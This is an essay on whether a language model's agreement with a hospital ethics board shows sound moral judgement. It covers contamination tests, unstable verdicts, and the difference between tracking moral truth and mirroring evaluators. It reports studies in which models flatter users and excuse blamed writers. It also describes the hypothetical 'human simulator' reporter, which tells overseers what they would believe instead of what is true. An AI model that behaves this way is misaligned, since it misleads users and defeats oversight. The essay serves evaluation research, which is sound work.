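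The board could also change a detail that doesn't matter, such as the colour of the trolley, and check that the answer stays the same. Finally, it could keep the moral structure and replace everything else. In one such case, smoke is drifting towards a ward with five patients, and a porter can turn on a fan that would send it into a room with one patient, who would die. But a fire door is about to close and protect the five anyway.

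| Case | Right answer | Model that memorized the text | Model that knows the type | Model that learned the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trolley | May pull | Right | Right | Right |
| Trolley of another colour, reworded | May pull | Unreliable | Right | Right |
| Slope stops the trolley | Don't pull | Probably wrong | Probably wrong | Right |
| Smoke and fire door | Don't turn on the fan | Unreliable | Unreliable | Right |

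The board should also ask the model how many people will die if nobody pulls the lever. A model that answers "five" in the slope version has misread the case, which is a different fault from approving of a pointless killing. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), the original prompt asks for a yes or no and the number of deaths, but introduces the case only with the words "You know the Trolley Problem". The researchers added a version that describes the tracks, because the name alone might trigger a trained response instead of reasoning about the case.

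The board would do well to invent its own changes to the cases, because future models can also learn from published ones. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) lists altered trolley problems with lobsters, sleeping people and sentient robots on the tracks, along with counts of people's votes.

### When the familiar answer becomes wrong

Researchers have run tests much like the slope case on questions of medical ethics. In 2025 Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, described a study in which Shelly Soffer and colleagues altered well-known dilemmas. In one, parents refuse on religious grounds to let their child have a life-saving blood transfusion. When the researchers changed the story so that the parents had already consented, many models still recommended overriding a refusal. On the original case, the same recommendation would have looked like careful judgment about the limits of parents' authority.

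Schröder and colleagues made smaller changes to 30 of the scenarios behind the correlation of 0.95. People gave cutting off an elder's beard to shame him an average rating of −2.94. When the researchers changed "shame" to "shave", the rating rose to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the two acts −3.90 and −3.82. It also rated closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito almost as harshly as closing it on an elderly neighbour. Familiarity with the type of scenario explains this better than verbatim memory does, since the researchers had put even the original scenarios into a new format.

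The model did respond to another change, though. When someone took, rather than broke, a wounded combatant's hand to get information, the model's rating rose by 1.35 and people's rose by 1.14. So a model can respond to a relevant detail in one case but not in another, and a board that tried only one altered case could easily get the wrong impression.

### Cases the model cannot have read

Another approach is to use cases that nobody has published. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) first gave six models and members of the public 12 moral scenarios from published research. Other people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of five skills, and four did better at picking out the morally relevant features. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 12 scenarios adapted from an unpublished collection, three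 models did significantly worse than the public at picking out those features. The researchers estimate that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a member of the public's about 53% of the time on the published cases and 41% on the new ones.

This drop looks like the effect of contamination, but the new scenarios also contained irrelevant details that the models had to ignore, and most of the published ones did not. The experiment can't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of those details. Even on the new scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the public at drawing an overall moral conclusion, which is the skill closest to what the board tests. Professional philosophers did not do significantly better than the public on any of the skills.

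Researchers who need more cases than they can write often take them from the internet and try to disguise them. Russo and colleagues took their dilemmas from a Reddit forum that they knew models learn from. They had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in plainer terms, asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified. This removes the forum's style, but a model could still have learned the verdict on a story without recognising where the story came from.

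A case can also be too recent for a model to have read. Zhu and Lazar (2026) provide a test of this kind in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, although that wasn't their purpose. They used MoReBench, a 2025 set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Leading models wrote their own checklists, which covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Checklists from four small models released before 2025 covered 81% to 86%. Those small models came out before the philosophers' checklists existed, so they can't have memorized them and must have learned something more general about which considerations matter.

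This may not show much, however. A long enough list of generic points will cover most of what a philosopher would write, and the small models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas covered only 54% to 58% of the checklist points. The checklists also record considerations, not verdicts.

Another weakness of recent cases is that they rule out memory of the particular case but not familiarity with the type. A quarrel about a wedding that someone posted last week isn't in the training data, but thousands of other wedding quarrels are.

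Developers could deal with this more directly by training two models on the same text, except that one never sees any discussion of trolley problems, and then asking both about the lever. If that model gives the same verdict as the other, it didn't learn the verdict from those discussions. Models trained only on text written before a certain date take the idea further. Removing every discussion of a case is easier for a famous dilemma, which has a name and a few recognisable features. It would be very hard for the burning cat, because a developer would have to remove nearly everything anyone has written about cruelty, including most novels and newspapers.

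### How steady are the verdicts?

A model that has learned a moral rule should also give the same verdict when only the presentation changes. The largest test of this is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They gathered 2,939 posts from the same kind of Reddit forum, using only the first three months of 2025 to reduce overlap with training data, and made 11 altered versions of each. They then collected about 129,000 verdicts on who was at fault in the altered posts from four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B).

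Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what we would expect from chance, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of the original posts when asked three times. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. One of these retellings kept the first person and mainly replaced the forum's own language, for instance by ending with "Am I at fault?", and still changed 21.3%. We would expect this if the models had partly learned how the forum responds to posts that sound like its own. But a story in the third person can also give a slightly different impression of the people in it, and the researchers didn't ask human readers to judge the retellings.

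They also added sentences meant to influence the verdict, which changed 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him.

How the researchers asked affected the verdicts as much as the story did. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Giving the models the post with no instructions changed 55%, partly because the models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead of blame. So a board that tests a model with yes-or-no questions and then lets doctors chat with it has tested something rather different from what the doctors will use.

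These were everyday disputes, and most of the instability came from the less clear ones. Verdicts that the other person was at fault changed only 8.9% of the time. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed much more often, though the paper gives both 30.2% and 54.0% as the rate. This is mildly reassuring about settled cases but much less reassuring about the contested case of the macaques.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. They put a short unrelated story before each case, for example one about a bad smell. After unpleasant stories, Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, was on average more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action. Pleasant and neutral stories also made it less likely to do so, so much of the effect may have come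 simply from adding text. GPT-4.1 was much steadier, with no significant effect on two of the three sets of cases.

Newer models still get some easy questions wrong, at least outside ethics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions, in groups of four close variants, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Some drop was inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. The researchers had also picked questions that some model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The board therefore can't use these results to estimate how often a leading model would get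 written moral questions wrong. But they are a reason to ask each question several times, in several versions, before counting a match.

### Don't people learn morality this way too?

Board members learned from parents, teachers and stories that it is wrong to burn cats, rather than working it out for themselves. Rewarding a model for approved answers in later training is fairly similar to praising a child. If learning morality from one's culture disqualified a judge, it would disqualify the board members too.

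The reply is right about where moral beliefs come from. Someone who learned the multiplication table from a teacher still knows it, and a model that learned from books that cruelty is wrong may know that too. But the board wants to know what a test shows, and a human candidate who had read the answer key would pose the same problem as a model that had.

People usually come to a test case fresh. Someone who first hears about the trolley problem at nineteen has to answer from what they learned elsewhere in life, so the answer shows something about how they handle a new case. A language model has usually been trained on the published dilemmas, and much of the commentary, before anyone tests it. Children also learn from more than verdicts. A girl who hits her brother sees him cry, and sooner or later he hits her back. A model has only descriptions of such things, although nobody knows how much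 worse this makes its verdicts.

Irrelevant things besides the order of questions can sway people. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful around the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. If the board rejected every judge who was open to irrelevant influences, it would probably have to reject everyone, so it should give its altered cases to some people as well as to the model. If most of the people notice the slope and the model's answer is still to pull the lever, the board can't excuse that answer by saying that everyone learns morality from their culture.

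## Can agreement tell a judge that tracks moral truth from one that predicts its evaluators?

New and altered cases can show that a judge is doing more than remembering, but not whether it is working out what is right or what its evaluators would say. A model that leaves the lever alone in the altered trolley case because of the slope has understood the case. But the board members notice the slope too, so a model that had only learned to predict the board would also leave the lever alone.

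A truth-tracker is a judge whose verdicts depend on what is morally right, if anything is, while a mirror is one whose verdicts depend on what its evaluators would say. If an illness made every evaluator approve of burning cats, the mirror would start to approve of it too, but the truth-tracker would not. When the evaluators are right about a case, though, an accurate mirror and an accurate truth-tracker give the same verdict.

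A judge that merely predicts what sensible people think is a good guide to questions on which they agree. But the board is divided about the macaques, so the judge's answer there depends on whose view it predicts. If it predicts the view of whoever is asking, members on both sides will think that a certified judge agrees with them.

### Twenty matches again

Suppose a truth-tracker and a mirror each match the board on 95% of settled cases. The likelihood ratio for any number of matches, n, is

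(0.95 ÷ 0.95)ⁿ = 1

so a million matches would leave the odds between them exactly where they started.

The mirror would probably do better than that, since matching the board is all it does. A truth-tracker loses a point whenever the board's own answer is wrong. If the mirror matches 99% of the time and the truth-tracker 95%, twenty straight matches give

(0.99 ÷ 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 2.3

in favour of the mirror. A hundred straight matches favour it by about 62 to 1.

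A board member might start out thinking the model is equally likely to be a truth-tracker, a mirror, or the poor judge from the board's original calculation, who gets 60% of settled cases right. After twenty matches, she can practically rule out the poor judge. She should now be about 70% confident that the model is a mirror and 30% confident that it is a truth-tracker. The perfect score has therefore slightly lowered her confidence that the model is a truth-tracker, which started at 33%.

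A miss favours the truth-tracker over the mirror by five to one, and a record of nineteen matches and one miss favours it by about 2.3 to 1. But the board shouldn't look for models that fail, because a miss favours the poor judge even more. The useful misses are those where the board re-examines the case and decides that the model was right.

### The diamond and the camera

The same problem arises with plain facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the security camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond seems safe.

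Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The predictor must have some information about the fake, or it could not have predicted the video so well. So the developers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about simple situations where people are sure what happened, and hope it will be just as honest about complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. People believe the truth in the simple situations, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same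 score. But when a thief leaves a fake that would fool a person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there.

Human labels can even favour the human simulator, because training adjusts a model to match the labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose people label a thousand situations and get twenty wrong. The direct translator matches 980 labels, while the human simulator can match all thousand because it makes the same mistakes as the people. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters can get the same training score, and the outcome depends on something else, such as which is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that direct translation would be the natural thing to learn, but they could not find a way to guarantee it.

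Moral labels make the problem worse in two ways. First, someone could in principle walk into the vault and examine the diamond. The 2021 report is deliberately limited to questions with clear factual answers, which excludes questions like the one about the macaque. Second, the predictor has to track the diamond to predict what the camera will show. A language model has to track what people consider wrong to predict what they write, but it needs to track what is actually wrong only if wrongness itself affects what they write. So it is not clear that a language model contains any moral information, beyond information about opinion, for an honest reporter to translate.

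### Verdicts that follow the user

There is good evidence that language models adjust their moral verdicts to the person asking. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had blamed the writer, eight models excused the writer 42% of the time on average. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". In such cases the models were not following the forum's judgment, but they may have been adjusting to the writer or simply being lenient.

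One can separate leniency from deference by letting both parties to a quarrel tell the story. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 quarrels. The models had to answer only that the person writing was at fault or was not. This is how often each model cleared both parties, when the researchers used the interface meant for developers and when they used the ordinary chat website:

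| Model | Developer interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

A model can clear both parties to a quarrel without contradicting itself. In one case, a fifteen-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother's version describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. A sensible person might think neither did much wrong, and the models had no way to say so directly. But this can't explain why the same model clears both parties twice as often when it answers the same question on a website. Klem and Peters suspect that the companies' hidden instructions to be warm and supportive raise the rate, though their experiment couldn't identify the cause. A board that tested Claude through the developer interface would underestimate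 how often it tells doctors what they want to hear.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) comes closer to the diamond case. It compares the verdicts that seven models gave to users with the same models' independent evaluations of the same posts. The verdicts given to users were systematically more agreeable or more non-committal. So the models could produce a less flattering verdict but often didn't give it to the user.

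However, models don't simply adopt whatever view they hear. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them an argument for a different rating. When the new rating was one or two points away, the models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7% to 24%. The difference mostly remained after the researchers controlled for how persuasive the arguments were. This counts somewhat against the idea that the models track moral truth, since a position isn't less likely to be right because it is far from one's own.

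Whether a model adopted a planted rating also depended on whose rating it was told it was. GPT-4o, released in 2024, adopted the rating in 91% of trials when told it was the model's own earlier answer, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it came from another AI. These gaps were much smaller in newer models. In another experiment, each model debated three copies of itself, each assigned a position. The two weakest models lost confidence with every extra opponent, while the stronger ones held firm as long as one copy took their side.

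An AI that gives everyone the same answer isn't just echoing the person asking, which might reassure a board, but it could still be predicting its evaluators. Delphi's answers didn't depend on who was asking, and its builders had designed it to predict crowdworkers' judgments.

Researchers disagree about which part of training makes models defer. Cheng and colleagues found that the human preference data that developers train on rewards flattering answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed a small open model, SmolLM3, through its training. Before the model learned to imitate sample answers, it reassured 5% of the writers whom the forum had blamed. Afterwards it reassured 62%, and training on preferences then lowered the figure to 52%. In that model, at least, the sample answers seem to have caused most of the deference.

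### Cases where the evaluators are wrong

If more agreement can't distinguish a judge that tracks moral truth from one that predicts its evaluators, the board needs cases where the two would disagree, which are cases where the evaluators are wrong. Suppose a judge that tracks truth gets 80% of these cases right and one that predicts its evaluators gets 10% right. Each right answer then multiplies the odds that the judge is tracking truth by eight, and three in a row multiply them by 512.

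A board will change any answer it knows is wrong, so it needs a way to find its remaining errors that doesn't depend on what its members currently think about the case.

One way to tell the two judges apart is to give the evaluators different information. Christiano and colleagues consider letting one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, so that the operator can supply labels the observers would get wrong. Similarly, a hospital could give half its board a short summary of a dispute over a feeding tube, and the other half the full file, which includes a letter in which the patient set out her wishes. The model would read the full file and be told that the members who read only the summary will grade its answer. A model that predicts its graders would give the verdict the summary supports.

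Christiano and colleagues also explain how a bad reporter could survive their version of this test. It could simulate a better-informed person, one who thinks of everything the operator thought of, and would fail only where no human understood what was happening. In the same way, a model that predicts the members with the full file would pass the hospital's test. Each test catches a mirror of some particular group:

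| What the verdict depends on | Likely answer about the macaques | Cases that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The view of the person asking | Whatever that member thinks | The same case, put by people on both sides |
| What most evaluators think now | The majority's view | Cases most evaluators get wrong |
| What well-informed evaluators think | The view of those who know the file | Cases that well-informed people get wrong |
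| What evaluators would think after reflection | Possibly a view nobody holds yet | Cases people get wrong even after reflection |

Another way to find errors is to look for contradictions. If people give incompatible verdicts on two versions of the same question, at least one verdict is wrong, and nobody has to know which. Suppose the board's members reverse their verdict on 30% of cases when someone changes the order or the wording. A mirror that copied them faithfully would do the same, while a truth-tracker might do so 5% of the time. If the model gives consistent verdicts on twenty such pairs, the likelihood ratio is

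(0.95 ÷ 0.70)²⁰ ≈ 450

in favour of the truth-tracker over that mirror. A model with consistently bad values would still pass, so the board would have to combine this test with its ordinary one.

Developers could also test a larger historical error by training a model only on text from a society that accepted slavery and seeing whether it condemned slavery anyway. If it approved, as a model that merely reflected that society would, we would have reason to doubt our own models too. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* argues that when very many people disagree with us, we can't account for our own reliability until we can explain how they went wrong, and that the explanation must not apply equally well to us. Pointing out that a stick is in water, for example, explains why someone wrongly thinks it is bent. If the same training method produces approval of slavery from one set of texts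 and condemnation from another, the method can't be what makes the second model right. The difference must come from the texts, and so from the people who wrote them.

### Omission bias and the word "no"

The best-known comparison of biases in models and people doesn't clearly favour either hypothesis. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) began by comparing the responses of 285 Americans with those of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chat version of Llama 3.1 to 22 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle at work or save water in a drought.

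In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would do more good, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. The pattern was starker in dilemmas about helping others through personal sacrifice. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

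Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer no however a question was worded, and so gave opposite advice depending on the wording. For example, someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem could ask whether to leave the call to help, or whether to stay on the call instead of helping. 404 Media puts the average gap between the two wordings at 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same lean towards "no" in other models of that generation, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

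Either kind of judge could share a human bias. A judge that predicts people with an omission bias would show that bias, but so would one that tracks moral truth and has learned some bad habits of reasoning from people. Many philosophers also think that doing harm really is worse than allowing it. If they are right, some of what psychologists call omission bias is correct moral judgment, and a judge that tracks moral truth would share it. The same doubt applies to *A moral Turing test*, where two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced people's greater reluctance to sacrifice someone by pushing him than by pulling a lever. The board can't call these patterns errors without taking a side on a contested question. The roommate questions are better evidence of error, because no moral theory implies that you should neither leave the call nor stay on it.

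An amplified bias is evidence against the model being an accurate predictor of its evaluators, since an accurate predictor would reproduce the bias at its human strength. If the bias is an error, it is also evidence against the model accurately tracking moral truth. It suggests instead that the model's mistakes tend to lie in the same direction as ours. This matters for the harder test with an imperfect answer key, which relies on the assumption that the judge's mistakes are independent of the board's.

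People barely have the lean towards "no", so it isn't a copy of their verdicts. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that in the last of the four studies, the chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without chat training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version that researchers had tuned on data about how people behave in psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases may come from chat training, and that a judge might reflect what evaluators like to hear, which can differ from what they would decide. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers is therefore not enough to detect such faults.

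These results come from older models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer ones on twenty dilemmas, with about 1.35 million questions. A model that answers no may be biased towards the word "no", towards the position of "no" in the list of options, or towards rejecting what the question proposes. Huang separated these biases by swapping the order of the options, asking both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option, but no clear bias towards rejecting what was proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions. With neutral labels, it had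 a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, so it tended to answer both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it.

(Even the labels can matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the answers.)

The models' moral judgments were still fairly stable when measured in other ways. Huang had the models rate each course of action separately on number scales, and also write their decisions in their own words for a second model to classify. The two methods largely agreed, with a typical correlation of 0.87. A board looking for shared moral errors should use methods like these first, or it may mistake a bias toward the word "no" for a moral view.

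Finding no human biases in a judge's answers wouldn't show that it tracks moral truth either, because answers chosen by coin flip would also show no omission bias. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) makes the same point about decisions in general.

### What if moral truth depends on us?

So far the contrast has assumed that there is a moral truth, which a mirror could miss. Moral realists accept this, and for them a mirror can be wrong even where every evaluator agrees. But they need to explain how any judge could track moral truth. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* describes two common answers. Some realists think that moral facts affect history, because societies built on false moral beliefs tend to break down. Others think that people discover moral truths by reasoning. A model might then notice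 something the whole board had missed, either because it had read more history than they had, on the first view, or because it reasoned better, on the second. The paper finds both answers hard to reconcile with history, since societies that practised slavery and torture lasted for thousands of years, and their members could reason as well as we can.

Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that to have an ethics of its own, and not merely its designers', an AI system would need to derive its own principles, aim to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. He compares Deep Blue, which played chess with rules that people had supplied, with AlphaGo, whose new moves professional Go players went on to study. A system that met Lu's conditions would no longer just reflect its designers' views, but it might not track moral truth. People accepted that AlphaGo's strange moves were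 good because AlphaGo won, but there would be no comparable test for a model's strange moral principles.

Constructivists think that moral truths are fixed by what we would judge under suitable conditions, for example if we reasoned from our own values without making mistakes. Street, for instance, holds that moral truths depend on our values. A constructivist board may want a model that predicts the board's own idealized judgments, and such a model would also track moral truth. It would still differ from a model that predicts whatever the members currently think. A drawback of the view is that it may excuse past moral errors. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* notes that Street might have to admit that people who thought slavery just were often as reliable as we are. If their values implied that slavery was just, a model that endorsed it could have been tracking the moral truth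 for them.

A relativist thinks that moral claims are true or false relative to the standards of a person or a community. On this view, the board has to decide whose standards the model should apply, and hospitals in two countries might correctly certify models that disagree. But a model that predicts its evaluators can still be wrong, because people misapply their own standards. If the hospital's standards forbid experiments on people who can't consent, and the members approve one because they like the researcher, a model that predicts their approval gives the wrong answer by the hospital's own standards. So for a relativist, the useful distinction is between applying a community's standards correctly and predicting what its members will say.

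Expressivists hold that calling the macaque experiment wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. An expressivist board member can still object to a mirror, even though her view seems to leave no moral truth for a judge to track. She disapproves of burning the cat because of what it does to the cat, and she wants a judge that responds to the same thing, whereas the mirror responds to her disapproval. When she imagines the illness that would make the whole board approve of burning cats, she disapproves of burning them in that situation too, so she disapproves of a judge that would change its verdict along with the board's.

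### Opinion now and opinion after reflection

Suppose five of the board's nine members would permit the macaque experiment. A model of the board's current opinion would permit it too, but a model of the board's opinion after reflection might forbid it, because it predicts that seven of the nine would oppose the experiment after a year of reading, argument and visits to the animal house. Most people would find the second model more useful, whatever they think about moral truth.

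The board could test for this ability on smaller disputes. Before each one, members record their opinions, the model predicts what they will think after deliberating, and someone seals the prediction. The members then read the files and argue without consulting the model, and open the sealed prediction at the end. Sealing the predictions removes the weakness in McGrath's record of past disagreements, which was that a merely persuasive judge could build one.

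The informative disputes are those in which the majority changes its mind. Suppose a mirror of present opinion predicts 10% of these reversals and a good model of reflection predicts 60%. If the model gets six out of ten right, the likelihood ratio is

(0.6 ÷ 0.1)⁶ × (0.4 ÷ 0.9)⁴ ≈ 1,800

in favour of the model of reflection. The board would also need to include disputes in which nobody changed sides, to catch a model that always predicts a reversal.

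But a change of mind isn't always an improvement. Members may give in because they are tired or because the chair is forceful. They may also reach different conclusions depending on which argument they hear first, and then there is no single opinion after reflection for a model to predict. Even a year of honest reflection doesn't guarantee the truth. Koon's Transarcturians could discuss their forests for a century and still agree that it was wrong to enter them, as long as nobody found out about the thorium. A constructivist can reply that their reflection isn't ideal until it includes the thorium, but a board that is still deliberating doesn't know which facts it is missing.

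## Can a model reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons?

Imagine two judges taking the research board's test. The first follows the rule "do not cause serious suffering", and the second follows "do not do what most people condemn". Suppose a narrow majority of people would allow the macaque experiment, as five of the board's nine members would.

| Case | "Do not cause serious suffering" | "Do not do what most people condemn" |
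|---|---|---|
| Burning a cat for fun | Wrong | Wrong |
| Leaving a neighbour without her lift to chemotherapy | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reading a novel on the bus | Permissible | Permissible |
| The macaque experiment | Wrong | Permissible |

The judges agree on the first three cases and would agree on many other settled ones, because people usually condemn acts that cause serious suffering. The board can't tell from a perfect score which rule a judge is following, but that rule determines the judge's answer about the macaques.

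The second judge mirrors public opinion, but a third judge might instead follow the rule "do not harm anyone who has not agreed to it". It condemns both burning the cat and the macaque experiment, so it agrees with the first judge even on the contested case. Now suppose the researchers offer to keep the macaques unconscious from infection until death. The first judge drops its objection, but the third does not. A board would have needed to know the judges' reasons to predict this, because their verdicts on the earlier cases were the same.

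*Beyond Ethical Alignment* calls a model that reaches correct answers for the wrong reasons highly unreliable, especially in new or ambiguous situations. A model that relies on a wrong reason still reaches the right verdict when the right reason supports the same one. But cases are often contested because considerations that usually support the same verdict conflict.

Reasons also matter apart from prediction. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that knowing that an act is wrong is different from understanding why. On her account, someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case with slightly different reasons. A judge might be right every time and still lack this understanding. The board could rely on such a judge's verdicts, but its members would be in the position McGrath described, unable to explain the verdicts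 to anyone or to act for the reasons that make them right.

### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, built a research programme around this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is how the speaker uses it in a concrete situation. Applied to morality, a model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

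A language model's good answers may suggest more competence than the model has, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. This is the reverse of Chomsky's view that speakers know more grammar than their slips and unfinished sentences suggest. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) summarise the problem by saying that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to reflect.

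The *Nature* paper proposes adversarial tests to expose imitation. One uses a case unlikely to be in the training data: a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* points out that this looks like incest but has different ethical implications. The child would be the son's genetic half-sibling, but the child's genetic parents would not be related to each other. A model that objects to inbreeding here has recognised the resemblance to incest but missed the fact that the genetic parents are unrelated.

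Haas and colleagues also want confirmatory tests, meant to provide positive evidence that a model's answers depend on the right considerations. Evaluators can change both morally relevant and irrelevant details of a question, as the board did with the trolley problem. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. It matters whether the lie protects a surprise party, but not whether someone tells it on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues add that norms vary between cultures, and that no clever question will solve that problem. They suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

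May does not believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and recommends testing one of the best models with a favourite dilemma. Both opinions could be correct, because such a test shows the reader only the model's performance, and a model could perform well without moral competence.

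Every test Haas and colleagues propose also measures performance, but the range of cases matters. A model that imitates moral reasoning has to keep doing so when evaluators change the facts in ways it has not met, and each change rules out some of the simpler ways to imitate it. If no question could distinguish the imitation from real moral reasoning, the difference would no longer matter for prediction, though it would still matter to Hills.

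### Picking out what matters

Kilov and colleagues found that several models did worse on new scenarios than on published ones. They were looking for something that verdicts don't reveal. They compare predicting people's moral judgments with predicting their answers in mathematics. A perfect predictor of those answers would repeat the common mistake that multiplying always makes a number bigger, so nobody would call it a good mathematician.

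They therefore divided moral competence into five skills: picking out the relevant features, weighting them, saying why each one matters, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. About 590 people compared answers in pairs in each experiment. The researchers reported their results on a logarithmic scale. Converted into percentages, they show how often assessors would prefer the model's choice of relevant features to that of a member of the public:

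| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude also went from better than the public to worse at weighting the features. A board that looked only at conclusions would have missed the decline, because those held up. (The assessors judged how well each answer reached its conclusion, not whether the conclusion was correct.)

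The comparison was a little unfair to the models. For each scenario, the researchers collected several human answers and used the best one, so the "member of the public" was someone who had made an effort. These models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The new scenarios were still short stories, though, in which the relevant facts were fairly easy to find.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar think that nearly all tests skip the search for morally relevant details. Whoever writes a three-sentence scenario has already picked out what matters, which they describe as doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading the last 1%. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, only one made models extract the moral details from a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs to know more.

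The board's macaque question has this fault. It mentions forty animals, a fatal infection and several thousand lives because the members have already decided that these facts matter. A model working for the hospital might instead receive a 200-page protocol, with a line on page 140 saying that each animal will spend its last year alone in a cage. If the model would give this fact its proper weight but never notices it, the board can't detect that failure with its twenty questions.

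### Marking the reasoning

If verdicts reveal so little, evaluators could mark the reasoning instead. *MoReBench* (2025) does this using rubrics that 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. Some of the dilemmas came from people seeking advice, and in others an AI system has to act.

Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, which specify what a good answer should consider or avoid. The expert gives each criterion a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental, and a second expert reviews the whole list. A language model then decides which criteria an answer meets. An answer gets full marks if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative one.

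The builders applied the rubrics to the reasoning that 14 models produced before giving their final answers. On average the models satisfied:

- 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice
- 54% of those about reasoning clearly
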